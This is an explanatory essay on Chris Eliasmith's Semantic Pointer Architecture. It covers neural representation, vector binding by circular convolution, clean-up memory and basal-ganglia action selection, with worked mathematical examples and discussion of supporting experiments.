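# Chris Eliasmith's "How to Build a Brain" and the Semantic Pointer Architecture

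## What is a semantic pointer, and what problem was it meant to solve?

*How to Build a Brain: A Neural Architecture for Biological Cognition* (Oxford University Press, 2013) is a book by Chris Eliasmith, a philosopher and engineer at the University of Waterloo in Canada. It presents a theory of how large groups of nerve cells produce perception, thought and action. Most chapters end with a tutorial in Nengo, his laboratory's simulation software. The book's central idea is the semantic pointer, a pattern of neural activity that summarizes a much richer body of information. The brain can recover much of that information from the pointer when a task requires it.

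Eliasmith (2010), in a draft of *How to Build a Brain*, observed that researchers who study perception and movement work with differential equations, statistics and signal processing, while researchers who study language, planning and reasoning mostly work with symbols and rules. Neither group's methods extend easily to the other's subject, yet an animal perceives, moves and thinks with a single brain. He proposed to join the two approaches through biology. His standard of success was Richard Feynman's line "What I cannot create I do not understand," which the physicist left on his blackboard.

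### The traditions behind the book

Three schools had dominated theories of cognition for half a century. The symbolic school treats the mind as software and usually models it with a production system, a set of if-then rules with a control structure that finds the rule whose "if" part fits the present situation. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver worked this way, and it solved elementary logic problems through steps that often matched the ones people reported. Connectionists build networks of simple, mostly identical nodes, which learn statistical regularities well and so are better than symbolic models at recognising objects or reading words. The dynamical school describes the mind with equations for change over time. Its standard example is the Watt governor, a spinning regulator that holds a steam engine at a steady speed without internal symbols or calculation.

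Eliasmith thought each school was partly right but judged explanations by how well they fit a metaphor. He compared the schools to nineteenth-century physicists arguing over whether light was a wave or a particle. He argued that researchers should judge explanations against measurements of actual brains.

That still leaves the question of what a theory of cognition has to explain, and here the book offers a list. Four criteria concern structured representations:

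- systematicity (whoever can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John");
- compositionality (the meaning of a whole comes from the meanings of its parts);
- productivity (a small vocabulary and some rules yield a vast number of thoughts);
- the "massive binding problem" of joining very many elements into one structure.

Other criteria concern performance: applying a rule of syntax to new material, robustness to noise and damage, adaptability, memory and scalability. The last two criteria, triangulation and compactness, apply to any good science. Triangulation means agreement with many kinds of data, and compactness means that a theory needs few special assumptions. The draft listed ten criteria, and the published book added scalability as an eleventh. It is reasonable to be somewhat suspicious of criteria that an author chooses for judging his own theory, but Eliasmith took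 much of the list from other people. Systematicity, compositionality and productivity come from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who used them in 1988 to attack connectionism.

### How a group of neurons can hold a number

The theory is based on the Neural Engineering Framework, a method that Eliasmith and Charles H. Anderson published in 2003. *An introduction to brain building*, a draft of the book's second chapter, explains the framework's three principles, which cover representation, transformation and dynamics.

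Representation comes first. Suppose a group of neurons has to carry a value $\mathbf{x}$, which may be a single number or a vector, meaning an ordered list of numbers. Each neuron has a preferred direction $\mathbf{e}_i$, the direction in which a change of $\mathbf{x}$ excites it most. Apostolos Georgopoulos and his colleagues found such preferences in the motor cortex of monkeys, where a given cell fires hardest when the arm moves one particular way. The current that enters neuron $i$ is

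$$J_i = \alpha_i\,(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}) + b_i .$$

The gain $\alpha_i$ sets how sensitive the neuron is, and the bias $b_i$ is its background input. The dot between $\mathbf{e}_i$ and $\mathbf{x}$ stands for the dot product, which multiplies matching elements of two vectors and adds up the results. For vectors of length one, the dot product is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, so it also measures similarity. Modellers still write the equation this way, and *From syllable representation via gesture generation to articulation* (2026) applies it to the control of speech movements.

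The current drives the neuron to emit spikes, brief electrical pulses. To read the value back, one multiplies each neuron's activity $a_i$ by a fixed weight, its decoder $\mathbf{d}_i$, and sums over the group:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_i \mathbf{d}_i\,a_i .$$

For example, two neurons can represent a single number $x$ between −1 and 1. The only possible preferred directions are up and down. The neuron that prefers up fires at $100 + 100x$ spikes per second, and the one that prefers down fires at $100 - 100x$. Decoders of $1/200$ and $-1/200$ then recover $x$ exactly. At $x = 0.5$, the rates are 150 and 50, and $150/200 - 50/200 = 0.5$.

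Real neurons do not respond linearly to their input, and they fire separate spikes rather than producing a smooth rate. In Eliasmith's simulation, two neurons reproduced a wavy input signal poorly, and thirty reproduced it well. His tutorial uses a hundred neurons with randomly varied sensitivities. Readers also push the input beyond the range the group was built for, where the neurons approach their maximum firing rates and the decoded value almost stops changing.

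Transformation needs only a different set of decoders. Instead of weights that recover $x$, the modeller finds weights that give the best estimate of some function $f(x)$, by the ordinary method of least squares. Eliasmith's example is a population of fifty neurons that outputs $x^2$. The two toy neurons could never do this, since any weighted sum of straight lines is another straight line. Neurons whose responses bend in different places can, and so the untidy variety of real cells, which looks at first like an obstacle to theory, turns out to be useful. The strength of the connection from neuron $i$ in one group to neuron $j$ in the next follows directly, in the form that *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives it:

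$$\omega_{ij} = \alpha_j\,\mathbf{e}_j\cdot\mathbf{d}_i^{f} .$$

According to the University of Waterloo's *Principle 1*, decoders have no directly observable counterpart in the brain. Theorists use them to factor the connection strengths between two groups of neurons into a part that reads out the sending group and a part that drives the receiving group.

The principle of dynamics treats the value a population carries as the state of a system that changes over time, and describes that change with control theory, the engineer's mathematics of steering systems towards goals. In the simplest case

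$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu ,$$

where $u$ is the input and $\dot{x}$ is the rate at which $x$ changes. With $A = 0$ and no input, $x$ stays where it is, and the network is a memory. It is a clumsy one, because new input piles on top of old: a network holding "cat" that then receives "dog" ends up with a sum of the two. If $A$ goes negative, the stored value fades to zero and leaves room for the next item. Eliasmith therefore builds a group of neurons that represents $x$ and $A$ together as a two-dimensional vector, decodes their product, and feeds the result back into the group. All three principles are at work in that one small circuit.

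Eliasmith (2010), in *How we ought to describe computation in the brain*, conceded that computational, dynamical and statistical accounts can all describe what brains do. He preferred control theory because it can handle noise and tie its variables to measurable parts of the physical system, which makes it more useful for intervening in the brain.

The framework turns a function supplied by the modeller into a network of neurons that approximates it, much as a compiler turns a programmer's code into instructions for a particular chip. *BioSpaun* (2016), a later paper from the same research programme, says that the framework covers how neural systems might compute but leaves open what brains in fact compute. The semantic pointer is Eliasmith's proposal for filling this deliberate gap.

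### The hypothesis, and the trouble with ordinary pointers

The book's hypothesis, as stated on the University of Waterloo laboratory's page for it, is that "higher-level cognitive functions in biological systems are made possible by semantic pointers." Each pointer holds only part of a meaning, and the brain can combine it with others, through an operation called binding, to build the larger structures that complex thought requires.

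In *Biological cognition*, a draft of the third chapter, Eliasmith first pictures concepts as points on the surface of a ball, with similar concepts close together. An ordinary ball would soon fill up, but each added dimension makes much more room. If any two vectors must be at least ten degrees apart, he calculates that 36 fit on a circle and 413 on a sphere. Yet even a space with hundreds of dimensions seems too small to hold everything a person knows about dogs, and nobody recalls all of it on hearing the word. He concludes that the brain never has the full content of a concept active at once, and instead works with something smaller that leads to the rest.

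In computer science, a pointer is a number that gives the address of some data in memory. A program can pass pointers around or put them in a list without touching the data, which saves a great deal of copying. When the program needs the data, it goes to the address and fetches them. Programmers call this dereferencing.

The analogy fails because a computer address, unlike a semantic pointer, has an arbitrary relation to its contents. You can't tell from the number 40,312 whether a photograph or a payroll is stored there, and neighbouring addresses may hold unrelated things. This works in computers because engineers laid out the memory and wrote the rules for reading it. Brains have no such engineer, and they mostly learn how their representations relate to one another. Arbitrary labels also raise what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem, the problem of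 explaining how a symbol inside a system comes to mean anything outside it.

A semantic pointer is a compressed version of what it points to, much as a thumbnail is a compressed version of a photograph. The compression is lossy, so some detail can't be recovered. But similar things get similar pointers, so the brain can learn something about a thing from its pointer alone.

### Shallow and deep meaning

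Eliasmith uses the term "shallow semantics" for comparing pointers directly, without unpacking them. He illustrates it by counting how often words occur in four books, *Moby Dick*, *Hamlet*, *Alice in Wonderland* and *Sense and Sensibility*. "Today" has the counts (1, 0, 1, 9), "tomorrow" has (1, 0, 1, 15) and "boat" has (330, 0, 0, 0). After scaling each vector to length one, the dot product of "today" and "tomorrow" is 0.998, and that of "today" and "boat" is 0.11. But the unrelated word "manners", at (1, 1, 1, 34), also scores 0.998 against "tomorrow", because Jane Austen used both words a lot. Four books are far too few, and practical systems use tens of thousands of documents. With a large collection, Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais built word vectors that scored 64.4 per cent on synonym questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language, against an average of 64.5 per cent for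 foreign applicants to American universities.

Eliasmith equates deep semantics with unpacking the pointer. People use deep semantics to paraphrase a sentence or answer a probing question about it. His evidence that people use both shallow and deep semantics comes mainly from the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and his collaborators. Karen Solomon and Barsalou asked volunteers whether the second word of a pair named a property of the first. The correct answer was no for both "cherry–card" and "banana–monkey", but people rejected "cherry–card" about 100 milliseconds faster. "Banana" and "monkey" go together in speech, so a quick check of word association is misleading and people have to think about actual bananas. A brain-imaging study of the same kind of task found activity in perceptual areas only when word association could not settle the answer.

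Kyle Simmons, Barsalou and others then looked at timing. In one scanning session they asked people either to think of words that a given word brought to mind, or to imagine a situation involving what the word referred to. The first task mostly engaged language areas such as Broca's area, and the second engaged areas active in mental imagery and memory for events. In another session the same people silently listed typical properties of things. Language areas dominated the first half of that task and perceptual areas the second half.

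These experiments are reasonable evidence for a fast process that relies on word association and a slower one that uses perception. They are much weaker evidence for semantic pointers, because they don't favor compression over other possible links between the two processes. Barsalou called the lack of a worked-out computational account perhaps the most pressing issue in the area, and Eliasmith presented his architecture as a way to supply one.

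### Compressing a handwritten digit, and getting it back

Eliasmith illustrates the idea with a vision model from his laboratory, built by Charlie Tang. Its input is a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images, at 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. The model passes these through layers of 1,000, 500 and 300 dimensions to a final layer of 50, expanding the input before compressing it. It takes many neurons to represent these dimensions. Each layer forms a statistical summary of the layer below, an arrangement modelled on the chain of visual areas from the primary visual cortex to the inferotemporal cortex, where the brain recognises objects. The 50 numbers in the final layer are the semantic pointer.

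Tang trained the first layer on photographs of natural scenes, and its units came to respond to edges at particular positions and angles, much as cells in the primary visual cortex do. The model then learned from 60,000 labelled digits and was tested on 10,000 new ones. According to the draft, it got fewer than 2 per cent wrong. That was a good score around 2010, though Eliasmith described it as typical of machine vision at the time, and image recognition has since improved so much that the number is only of historical interest. He also said that such models outperform people, but *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith, 2012), published with six colleagues, reported accuracy of about 98 per cent for people and 94 per cent for Spaun, the simulated brain at the centre of the book.

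The model can also run in reverse, which matters more here than its accuracy. When the fifty values at the top are fixed, the layers below generate the image that would most plausibly have produced them. The resulting digit keeps much of the original's character, including whether an 8 leans to one side. Averaging the pointers for all the 8s and unpacking the result produces a typical 8, and small random shifts around that average produce new examples. The average 2 is less convincing because it blends twos that have straight bottoms with twos that have loops, and Eliasmith admits that the category may really be two categories.

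Unpacking is also where a semantic pointer differs most from a computer pointer. Following a computer pointer returns exactly the data that was stored, whereas unpacking a semantic pointer produces a reconstruction and requires the whole perceptual hierarchy to be available. That would fit the activity in perceptual areas that Barsalou's group reported. In Eliasmith's account, unpacking stops at whatever level of detail the task needs. He does not suggest that the brain recreates an image on the retina, since no neurons run from the cortex back to it.

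Movement works the same way in reverse. The motor system expands a compact command, such as a target for the hand, through successive levels into joint forces and muscle tensions. Travis DeWolf, another member of the laboratory, built a model of reaching on this plan, in which similar high-level commands produce similar movements. However, his model did not learn its basic patterns of movement, and the digit model did not include time.

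### What the digits leave open

The demonstration is a limited success at symbol grounding. The pointer for a handwritten 8 gets its content from images of 8s, and no programmer specified what it stands for. Word vectors lack this grounding because they summarise only how words occur with other words.

But the fifty values that encode how an 8 looks do not place the number eight between seven and nine, so Spaun maps each visual pointer to a separate conceptual pointer. For concepts in general, modellers usually start from random vectors, according to Nengo's *Introduction to the Semantic Pointer Architecture*. A random vector is as arbitrary as a computer address, so its grounding has to come from the link between the concept and its perceptual pointer. The theory therefore needs to explain how a brain acquires that link.

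The Semantic Pointer Architecture also lacks an account of how the brain could learn the visual hierarchy. Hunsberger (2015) described how modellers train it in *How to Train Spaun's Visual System*. They first train each pair of neighbouring layers as a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network that learns to regenerate its own input. They then stack the layers and tune the whole network with backpropagation, which compares the output with the correct answer and passes the error backwards to adjust every connection. Each adjustment depends on the strengths of connections further up, and a biological synapse has no obvious way to access that information.

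In the draft, Eliasmith asks whether spiking networks could carry out the calculations this learning requires, and whether any biologically plausible rule could accomplish it. He also points out that his hierarchy lacks attention and the connections that skip levels in real cortex. In the 2012 paper, he and his colleagues state that a spike-based rule could learn the connection weights between Spaun's subsystems, but they computed those weights by optimisation because it was more efficient. *A Spiking Neural Model of the Mental Lexicon* (2026) also computes its decoders in advance, and explicitly distinguishes this from learning word associations through experience.

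## How can a list of numbers hold the structure of a sentence?

If a brain adds the semantic pointer vectors for "dog", "boy" and "chase", it gets the same sum for "the dog chases the boy" and "the boy chases the dog", because addition ignores order. To tell the two sentences apart, the brain also needs to attach each word to its role. In the first sentence, the dog is the agent, which does the chasing, and the boy is the theme, which is chased. The problem of how to attach words to roles is called the binding problem.

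One possible solution is to give each combination its own neurons. LISA, a model of analogy by John Hummel and Keith Holyoak, does this by giving every proposition a dedicated group of neurons. In *Compositionality and Biologically Plausible Models*, Eliasmith and Terrence Stewart, a member of his laboratory, worked out how many neurons this would require. A vocabulary of just 4,000 nouns and 2,000 verbs allows 32 billion sentences of the form "dog chases boy", and a human brain has only about 100 billion neurons.

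The neural blackboard of Frank van der Velde and Marc de Kamps avoids this explosion by connecting words temporarily to a fixed stock of slots, but every word must then be wired to every slot. Stewart and Eliasmith estimate that this would take about 50 square centimetres of cortex. *Biologically Plausible, Human-scale Knowledge Representation* (Crawford, 2014), a thesis from the same laboratory, puts the figure at 480, mostly because it assumes 200 slots instead of 20. The laboratory has a rival proposal, so I would trust both estimates only as rough guides.

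### Multiplying vectors

In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed binding vectors with the tensor product, which multiplies every element of one vector by every element of the other. The 2010 draft of the book's fourth chapter, also titled *Biological cognition*, gives this example:

$$(6,3)\otimes(2,5,4)=\begin{pmatrix}12&30&24\\6&15&12\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the top row by 6 and the bottom row by 3, then adding the rows, gets the second vector back. The result is (90, 225, 180), which is 45 times (2, 5, 4). A sentence is a sum of such grids, one for each role and the word that fills it.

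The lists quickly become too long. If each word is a list of 20 numbers, a bound pair has 400, and binding that pair to another role gives 8,000. Stewart and Eliasmith calculated that representing one sentence with an embedded clause, such as "the cat that the dog chased likes the mouse", would take 1.2 billion neurons with a realistic vocabulary.

Several researchers found ways to compress the grid, and Ross Gayler named the resulting family vector symbolic architectures. Eliasmith chose Tony Plate's version, holographic reduced representations, because it uses continuous values, as neurons do, and because Plate had worked out its capacity. He thought other versions would also serve. Plate's binding operation is circular convolution:

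$$c_j=\sum_k a_k\,b_{j-k}.$$

The indices wrap round, so the place before the first is the last. In effect, the operation adds up the grid of products along its diagonals and returns a vector as long as the two it started with. Take $\mathbf a=(1,2,0)$ and $\mathbf b=(0,1,3)$:

$$\begin{aligned}
c_0&=1\times0+2\times3+0\times1=6\\
c_1&=1\times1+2\times0+0\times3=1\\
c_2&=1\times3+2\times1+0\times0=5.
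\end{aligned}$$

So $\mathbf a\circledast\mathbf b=(6,1,5)$. Unbinding uses the approximate inverse of $\mathbf a$, which keeps the first element in place and reverses the rest, giving $\mathbf a'=(1,0,2)$. Convolving (6, 1, 5) with $\mathbf a'$ gives (8, 11, 17). This is a distorted version of $\mathbf b=(0,1,3)$, with each element multiplied by 3 and then increased by 8.

The distortion arises because $\mathbf a\circledast\mathbf a'$ is (5, 2, 2). An exact inverse would give (1, 0, 0), the equivalent of 1 in ordinary multiplication. The unwanted 2s add the 8s. An exact inverse usually exists, but Crawford avoided it because it performs poorly on noisy vectors, and vectors in neurons are always noisy.

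### Why three dimensions are not enough

The distortion does much less harm when vectors have more dimensions. For a random vector $\mathbf a$ of length one, the first element of $\mathbf a\circledast\mathbf a'$ is exactly 1, and the others vary around zero with a typical size of $1/\sqrt D$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. Together, these errors still form a substantial vector, but it points in a random direction and so resembles no particular word.

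With a large vocabulary, though, some wrong word will resemble the result by chance. Crawford measured this risk by generating 100,000 random concept vectors, with 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 dimensions, and packing one, three, five or seven bound pairs into a single vector. He then unbound one pair and compared the result with the right answer and with the closest wrong one. More pairs weakened the match with the right answer, since each pair gets a smaller share of a vector of fixed length. More dimensions made the matches less variable. He found a threshold that reliably separated right answers from wrong ones only at 512 dimensions, where it was a dot product of 0.3.

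### Encoding a sentence and changing it

With convolution in place of the tensor product, the sentence becomes

$$\mathbf P=\mathbf{verb}\circledast\mathbf{chase}+\mathbf{agent}\circledast\mathbf{dog}+\mathbf{theme}\circledast\mathbf{boy}.$$

Convolution obeys the same rules as ordinary multiplication, so unbinding the agent works term by term:

$$\mathbf{agent}'\circledast\mathbf P\approx\mathbf{dog}+\text{noise}.$$

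The verb and theme terms turn into vectors unlike any word. The brain can also change the sentence without taking it apart. Eliasmith's draft builds a transformation vector

$$\mathbf T=\mathbf{agent}'\circledast\mathbf{theme}+\mathbf{chase}'\circledast\mathbf{hug}+\mathbf{theme}'\circledast\mathbf{agent}.$$

Convolving $\mathbf T$ with $\mathbf P$ produces nine terms. Three of them, $\mathbf{theme}\circledast\mathbf{dog}$, $\mathbf{verb}\circledast\mathbf{hug}$ and $\mathbf{agent}\circledast\mathbf{boy}$, together encode "the boy hugs the dog", and the other six are noise.

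This method changes the whole structure at once, which can be a drawback. Lecture slides from the Centre for Theoretical Neuroscience's *Cognitive Modelling* course encode a scene with a red circle and a blue triangle, then apply a vector that replaces "circle" with "square". According to the slides, the blue triangle is unchanged, but by the algebra above it should not be, because convolving it with the replacement vector produces something unlike a blue triangle. To keep part of a structure unchanged, a modeller has to provide for it separately.

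Eliasmith tested the scheme with a network of 10,000 neurons, which had a quarter of a second to answer each of four questions about different sentences. One sentence was "the dog chasing the boy caused the boy to fall". It has three verbs, so he bound each role to its verb to separate the agent of "chase" from the agent of "fall". When asked who fell, the network produced a vector closer to "boy" than to any alternative. Another sentence, "the big star is beside the little star", contains the same noun twice, a case that the linguist Ray Jackendoff had posed as a challenge for neural theories. The network answered correctly because each star was bound to its own adjective. It also tolerated damage. On one question, it stayed accurate until he had removed an average of 1,221 of the 4,000 neurons in its central group.

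These demonstrations are small. Eliasmith translated the sentences and questions into vectors by hand, and he called his treatment "self-consciously superficial" because it left out how a brain would do this translation.

### Convolution in neurons

The formula for convolution mixes every element of one vector with every element of the other, which seems to demand a great deal of wiring. A Fourier transform simplifies it. The transform rewrites a list of numbers as a mixture of waves, and in that form convolution becomes multiplication of matching elements:

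$$\mathbf a\circledast\mathbf b=F^{-1}\big(F\mathbf a\odot F\mathbf b\big).$$

Here $F$ is the transform, $F^{-1}$ reverses it, and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. The first element of a list's Fourier transform is the sum of the list, which allows a quick check. The sums of (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 3) are 3 and 4, and their product, 12, is the sum of (6, 1, 5).

In Crawford's network, two groups of neurons hold the input vectors, and their connections to a middle group apply the Fourier transform. The middle group computes the products, and its outgoing connections reverse the transform and send the result to a fourth group. Because the transforms are linear, the Neural Engineering Framework can include them in the connection strengths. Unbinding uses the same network with one input rearranged. In the book's tutorial, readers build a small version, which Nengo's *Structured Representations*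 reproduces with 20 dimensions and 300 neurons per group.

The number of neurons in a full-sized version depends on the number of dimensions, which the laboratory revised more than once. Stewart and Eliasmith wanted 3,500 dimensions, enough to recover any of 100 terms from a vocabulary of 50,000 words with 99 per cent accuracy. The 2010 draft specified 2,400 dimensions with 100 neurons for each, or 240,000 neurons for binding. The published book reduced the number of dimensions to 500. In *9 mm^2 cortex regions*, a reader's question to the Nengo mailing list, Miller (2013) described these vectors as holding up to eight pairs of concepts from about 60,000. One reader's notes on the book give about 140,000 neurons for binding at 500 dimensions.

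That is 280 neurons per dimension instead of 100. A likely reason is that Fourier elements are complex numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes four ordinary multiplications. At the draft's density of 170,000 neurons per square millimetre, 140,000 neurons would cover about 0.8 square millimetres of cortex. Local connections in monkey cortex spread over about nine square millimetres, so the network would fit.

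Miller wondered why an early visual area would need vectors big enough for concepts such as "science". Stewart and Eliasmith had already acknowledged that different regions might use different numbers of dimensions, but they left open how those regions would communicate.

### Cleaning up the answer

Unbinding returns a noisy vector, and the brain must identify the word that vector stands for. The clean-up memory, which Stewart and Charlie Tang designed, does this with neurons that respond most strongly to input near their preferred direction. Each word has a few neurons whose preferred direction is that word's vector. Their firing threshold is high enough that they fire only when the input resembles that vector, and they then send out the clean vector. All the comparisons happen at once, whereas a Hopfield network, an older kind of memory that feeds its output back to its input, may need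 several rounds to settle.

The draft assigns ten neurons to each word, so an adult vocabulary of 60,000 words needs 600,000 neurons, or about 3.5 square millimetres of cortex. The number of neurons grows in proportion to the vocabulary. Devoting neurons to single words is a little awkward for a theory of distributed representation, and it was part of the complaint against LISA. But LISA also needed neurons for every possible sentence, and there are vastly more sentences than words.

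A limit of eight pairs would be too low for a rich concept. Eliasmith's pointer for "robin" would combine the robin's appearance, song and feel with facts such as that it is a bird, and birds have properties of their own. His solution is to chain memories. Querying "dog" might return a clean "mammal", and querying "mammal" might then return "animal".

In his simulations, a single 550-dimensional memory holding 80 pairs recovered only 3 per cent of items correctly. Doubling the dimensions raised this to 31 per cent, while two chained 550-dimensional memories recovered every item at 80 pairs and 84 per cent at 400. The extra information is in the stored vector for "mammal" rather than in the pointer for "dog", which only leads to it. So chaining depends on the clean-up memory already holding a great deal of knowledge, and on some process that chooses the next query.

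### Working out a rule from examples

So far the modeller has written every transformation by hand, but people can infer one from examples. If told that "the dog chases the boy" becomes "the boy chases the dog" and that "John loves Mary" becomes "Mary loves John", most people would turn "the bird eats the worm" into "the worm eats the bird".

If $\mathbf A$ is a structure before the change and $\mathbf B$ the structure after it, then $\mathbf A'\circledast\mathbf B$ is an estimate of the transformation. Each single estimate contains details peculiar to its example. Averaging reinforces what the examples share and blurs the rest. Eliasmith extended a method of Jane Neumann's so that a network could update its estimate as each example arrives:

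$$\mathbf T_{i+1}=\mathbf T_i-w_i\big[\mathbf T_i-(\mathbf A_i'\circledast\mathbf B_i)\big].$$

The weight $w_i$ controls how much the latest example counts. The network holds the rule in its neural activity, so it can learn the rule without changing any connection strengths.

Daniel Rasmussen, then a graduate student in the laboratory, used this to model Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard intelligence test. Each problem is a three-by-three grid of shapes with the last cell empty, and the person picks the missing cell from eight options. Rasmussen encoded each cell as a sum of pairs such as $\mathbf{shape}\circledast\mathbf{circle}+\mathbf{number}\circledast\mathbf{three}$. The model averages the transformations between neighbouring cells, applies that average to the cell before the gap, and chooses the option most similar to the result. The full model has separate mechanisms for problems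 that need other kinds of rules, such as completing a set of shapes across a row.

The draft reported that the model got 64 per cent of the induction problems correct and people got 63 per cent, but notes in the draft mark these scores as unfinished, and the book replaced them. The model's ability to apply its rule to new material is better evidence of learning. After learning "one more" from a simplified grid, it answered four triangles with five triangles and four squares with five squares. An earlier model of the test had all the necessary rules built in.

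But this success depends on how the modeller builds the number vectors. If "one", "two" and "three" were unrelated random vectors, the step from one to two would be no guide to the step from four to five. The averaging works only if the same binding turns each number into the next. The modeller therefore supplies a number system in which "add one" is a single operation, and the network infers which rule the grid follows.

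### Is this just a symbol system in disguise?

In 1990 Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued that Smolensky's scheme gave psychology nothing new. In a classical symbol system, a complex representation contains its parts, as the string "chases(dog, boy)" contains "dog". If neurons merely carry out the operations of such a system, the symbols explain thought and the neurons are an implementation detail, like the brand of chip that runs a word processor. McLaughlin later argued that a modeller can choose the binding vectors in a tensor product so that the whole contains its parts.

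Stewart and Eliasmith accepted this about tensor products and made two replies. The first was that even a faithful implementation would be worth having, because brain recordings could then be evidence for or against a theory of thought. This seems right, though it means conceding that the theory of thought might still be classical.

Their second reply was that convolution does not implement a classical system, because the vector for the whole sentence does not contain the vector for "dog", and the brain can extract only an approximation of it. Classical theorists usually credit people with an unlimited competence for complex sentences and attribute mistakes to limits of memory or attention. In the Semantic Pointer Architecture, mistakes follow from the representation. Every added pair or level of embedding makes the answer noisier, so errors should increase gradually with complexity, as they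 do in people, whereas a neural blackboard with ten noun slots would handle ten nouns easily and fail at the eleventh.

I think this establishes that the scheme is not classical in Fodor's sense, but it is weaker evidence that brains use convolution. Stewart and Eliasmith's simulations show that tensor products also degrade gradually once the neurons are noisy, so gradual degradation does not favor either method. The theory also did not predict the limit of about eight pairs. Eliasmith tested up to eight because George Miller had estimated the capacity of short-term memory at seven items, plus or minus two, and a modeller can raise the limit by adding dimensions. A stronger test would fix the number of dimensions in advance and compare the model's errors with people's, sentence by sentence. Stewart and Eliasmith wrote that their theory made numerical comparisons of this kind possible.

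### Later kinds of binding

Another weakness of convolution is that the order of binding makes no difference, so the agent of a theme and the theme of an agent receive the same vector. Binding roles to their verbs helps, but in a nested sentence, "the theme of chasing, within the agent of causing" still has the same vector as "the agent of chasing, within the theme of causing".

*Vector-Derived Transformation Binding*, a later paper from Eliasmith's group, proposes an operation in which the order of the two vectors does matter. It reshapes one vector into a square grid and uses the grid to transform the other vector a segment at a time. A 100-dimensional vector becomes a ten-by-ten grid, which transforms ten elements at a time. The paper compares this operation with convolution on lists and on stacks, where each new item goes on top of a nested structure. The new operation did as well as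 convolution on lists and better on stacks, but needed slightly more neurons.

Spatial semantic pointers, also from Eliasmith's laboratory, keep convolution but extend it to continuous quantities. Binding a vector $\mathbf X$ to itself repeatedly gives a series that can stand for whole numbers. In Fourier form, binding $k$ copies of $\mathbf X$ raises each of its elements to the power $k$, and $k$ need not be a whole number. A location can then be

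$$\mathbf S(x,y)=\mathbf X^{x}\circledast\mathbf Y^{y}.$$

A modeller can store a map in a single vector by binding each object to its location and adding the results. Unbinding "dog" from the map gives the dog's approximate position, and unbinding a position gives whatever is there. To move every object two units along at once, the modeller binds the whole map with $\mathbf X^{2}$.

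## How does the model choose what to do next, and what did Spaun show?

Binding and clean-up let a brain manipulate semantic pointers, but the brain must also choose which operation to run, on which pointers, and when. If a friend on the telephone asks you to describe only what you can see, your brain has to connect vision to speech. If the friend then asks what you can smell, your brain has to connect smell to speech instead. Eliasmith calls this the problem of control. In the draft of the book's fifth chapter, also titled *Biological cognition*, he suspects that theorists neglect it because a model of a single task doesn't need it.

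In Eliasmith's model, the basal ganglia, a cluster of structures beneath the cortex, choose what to do next. Parkinson's and Huntington's diseases damage these structures and impair thinking as well as movement, which is one reason to treat choosing a thought and choosing a movement as the same operation.

### From cortex to basal ganglia and back

In the Semantic Pointer Architecture, the cortex stores and transforms semantic pointers. The basal ganglia compare the cortex's current contents with the conditions of a set of IF–THEN rules and select the rule that matches best. The thalamus, which sits between the basal ganglia and the cortex, then carries out the THEN part of that rule by changing what the cortex holds. The basal ganglia compare these new contents with the rules, and the cycle repeats.

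The draft's example is reciting the alphabet, which takes 25 rules such as this one:

> IF working memory contains **letter** + **A**, THEN set working memory to **letter** + **B**.

Each word in bold is a vector of 250 numbers. The connections from cortex to basal ganglia act as a matrix $\mathbf M$ whose rows are the IF parts. If working memory holds $\mathbf w$, then

$$\mathbf s=\mathbf M\mathbf w$$

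lists the dot product of $\mathbf w$ with every condition. These similarities are the rules' utilities, the scores on which they compete. A second matrix, in the connections from thalamus to cortex, holds the THEN parts.

The output neurons of the basal ganglia fire by default and inhibit the thalamus. The basal ganglia select a rule by silencing the output neurons that suppress that rule in the thalamus.

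### The arithmetic of selection

Eliasmith's group took its selection circuit from a 2001 model by Kevin Gurney, Tony Prescott and Peter Redgrave. Each action's utility $u_i$ reaches the output neurons by two routes. Through the striatum, it inhibits only that action's own output. Through the subthalamic nucleus, it helps to excite every output equally, and the total excitation is half the sum of the utilities. Since neurons cannot fire at negative rates, the output for action $i$ is

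$$o_i=\max\Big(0,\ \tfrac12\sum_j u_j-u_i\Big).$$

If three actions have utilities of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the excitation is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.5, 0 and 0.3. The zero output releases the second action, and the other two stay blocked.

The circuit fails when the utilities are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6. The excitation is half their sum, 1.05, so the outputs are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.45. The second action still has the lowest output, but no output reaches zero, so no action is selected. Gurney and his colleagues therefore added a regulating circuit through another structure, the external globus pallidus, which receives similar inputs and adjusts the excitation. If it lowered the excitation to 0.8 here, the outputs would be 0.1, 0 and 0.2.

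In a simpler design, each input neuron would inhibit its own output and excite all the others. Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith rejected this design in *Dynamic Behaviour of a Spiking Model of Action Selection* because real neurons seldom both excite and inhibit other neurons. The anatomy they chose instead is still in question. In it, one type of striatal cell drives the outputs and another drives the regulating circuit, but in monkeys the pathways from these cells overlap heavily. Girard, Lienard and colleagues (2020) built that overlap into their model in *A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia*, and it still selected actions. The basal ganglia may therefore select actions in this general way even if the details of Gurney's wiring are wrong.

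### Copying instead of variables

The alphabet model breaks down if vision feeds working memory all the time. A B left in view keeps overwriting the memory, and the model never gets to C. Eliasmith's remedy is a gate, a group of neurons between the two areas that passes the signal on only when the thalamus allows it. A rule can then open the gate:

> IF visual cortex contains **letter** + anything, THEN copy visual cortex to working memory.

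The rule's condition is just the vector **letter**, which resembles **letter** + **F** about as much as **letter** + **Q**, so one rule covers the whole alphabet. A conventional production system would use a variable that takes the value of whichever letter appears. This rule instead moves the contents of one area to another without specifying what they are. In *Symbolic Reasoning in Spiking Neurons*, Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith suggest that commands like this one might replace variables in cognitive theories generally, if they prove sufficient for enough tasks.

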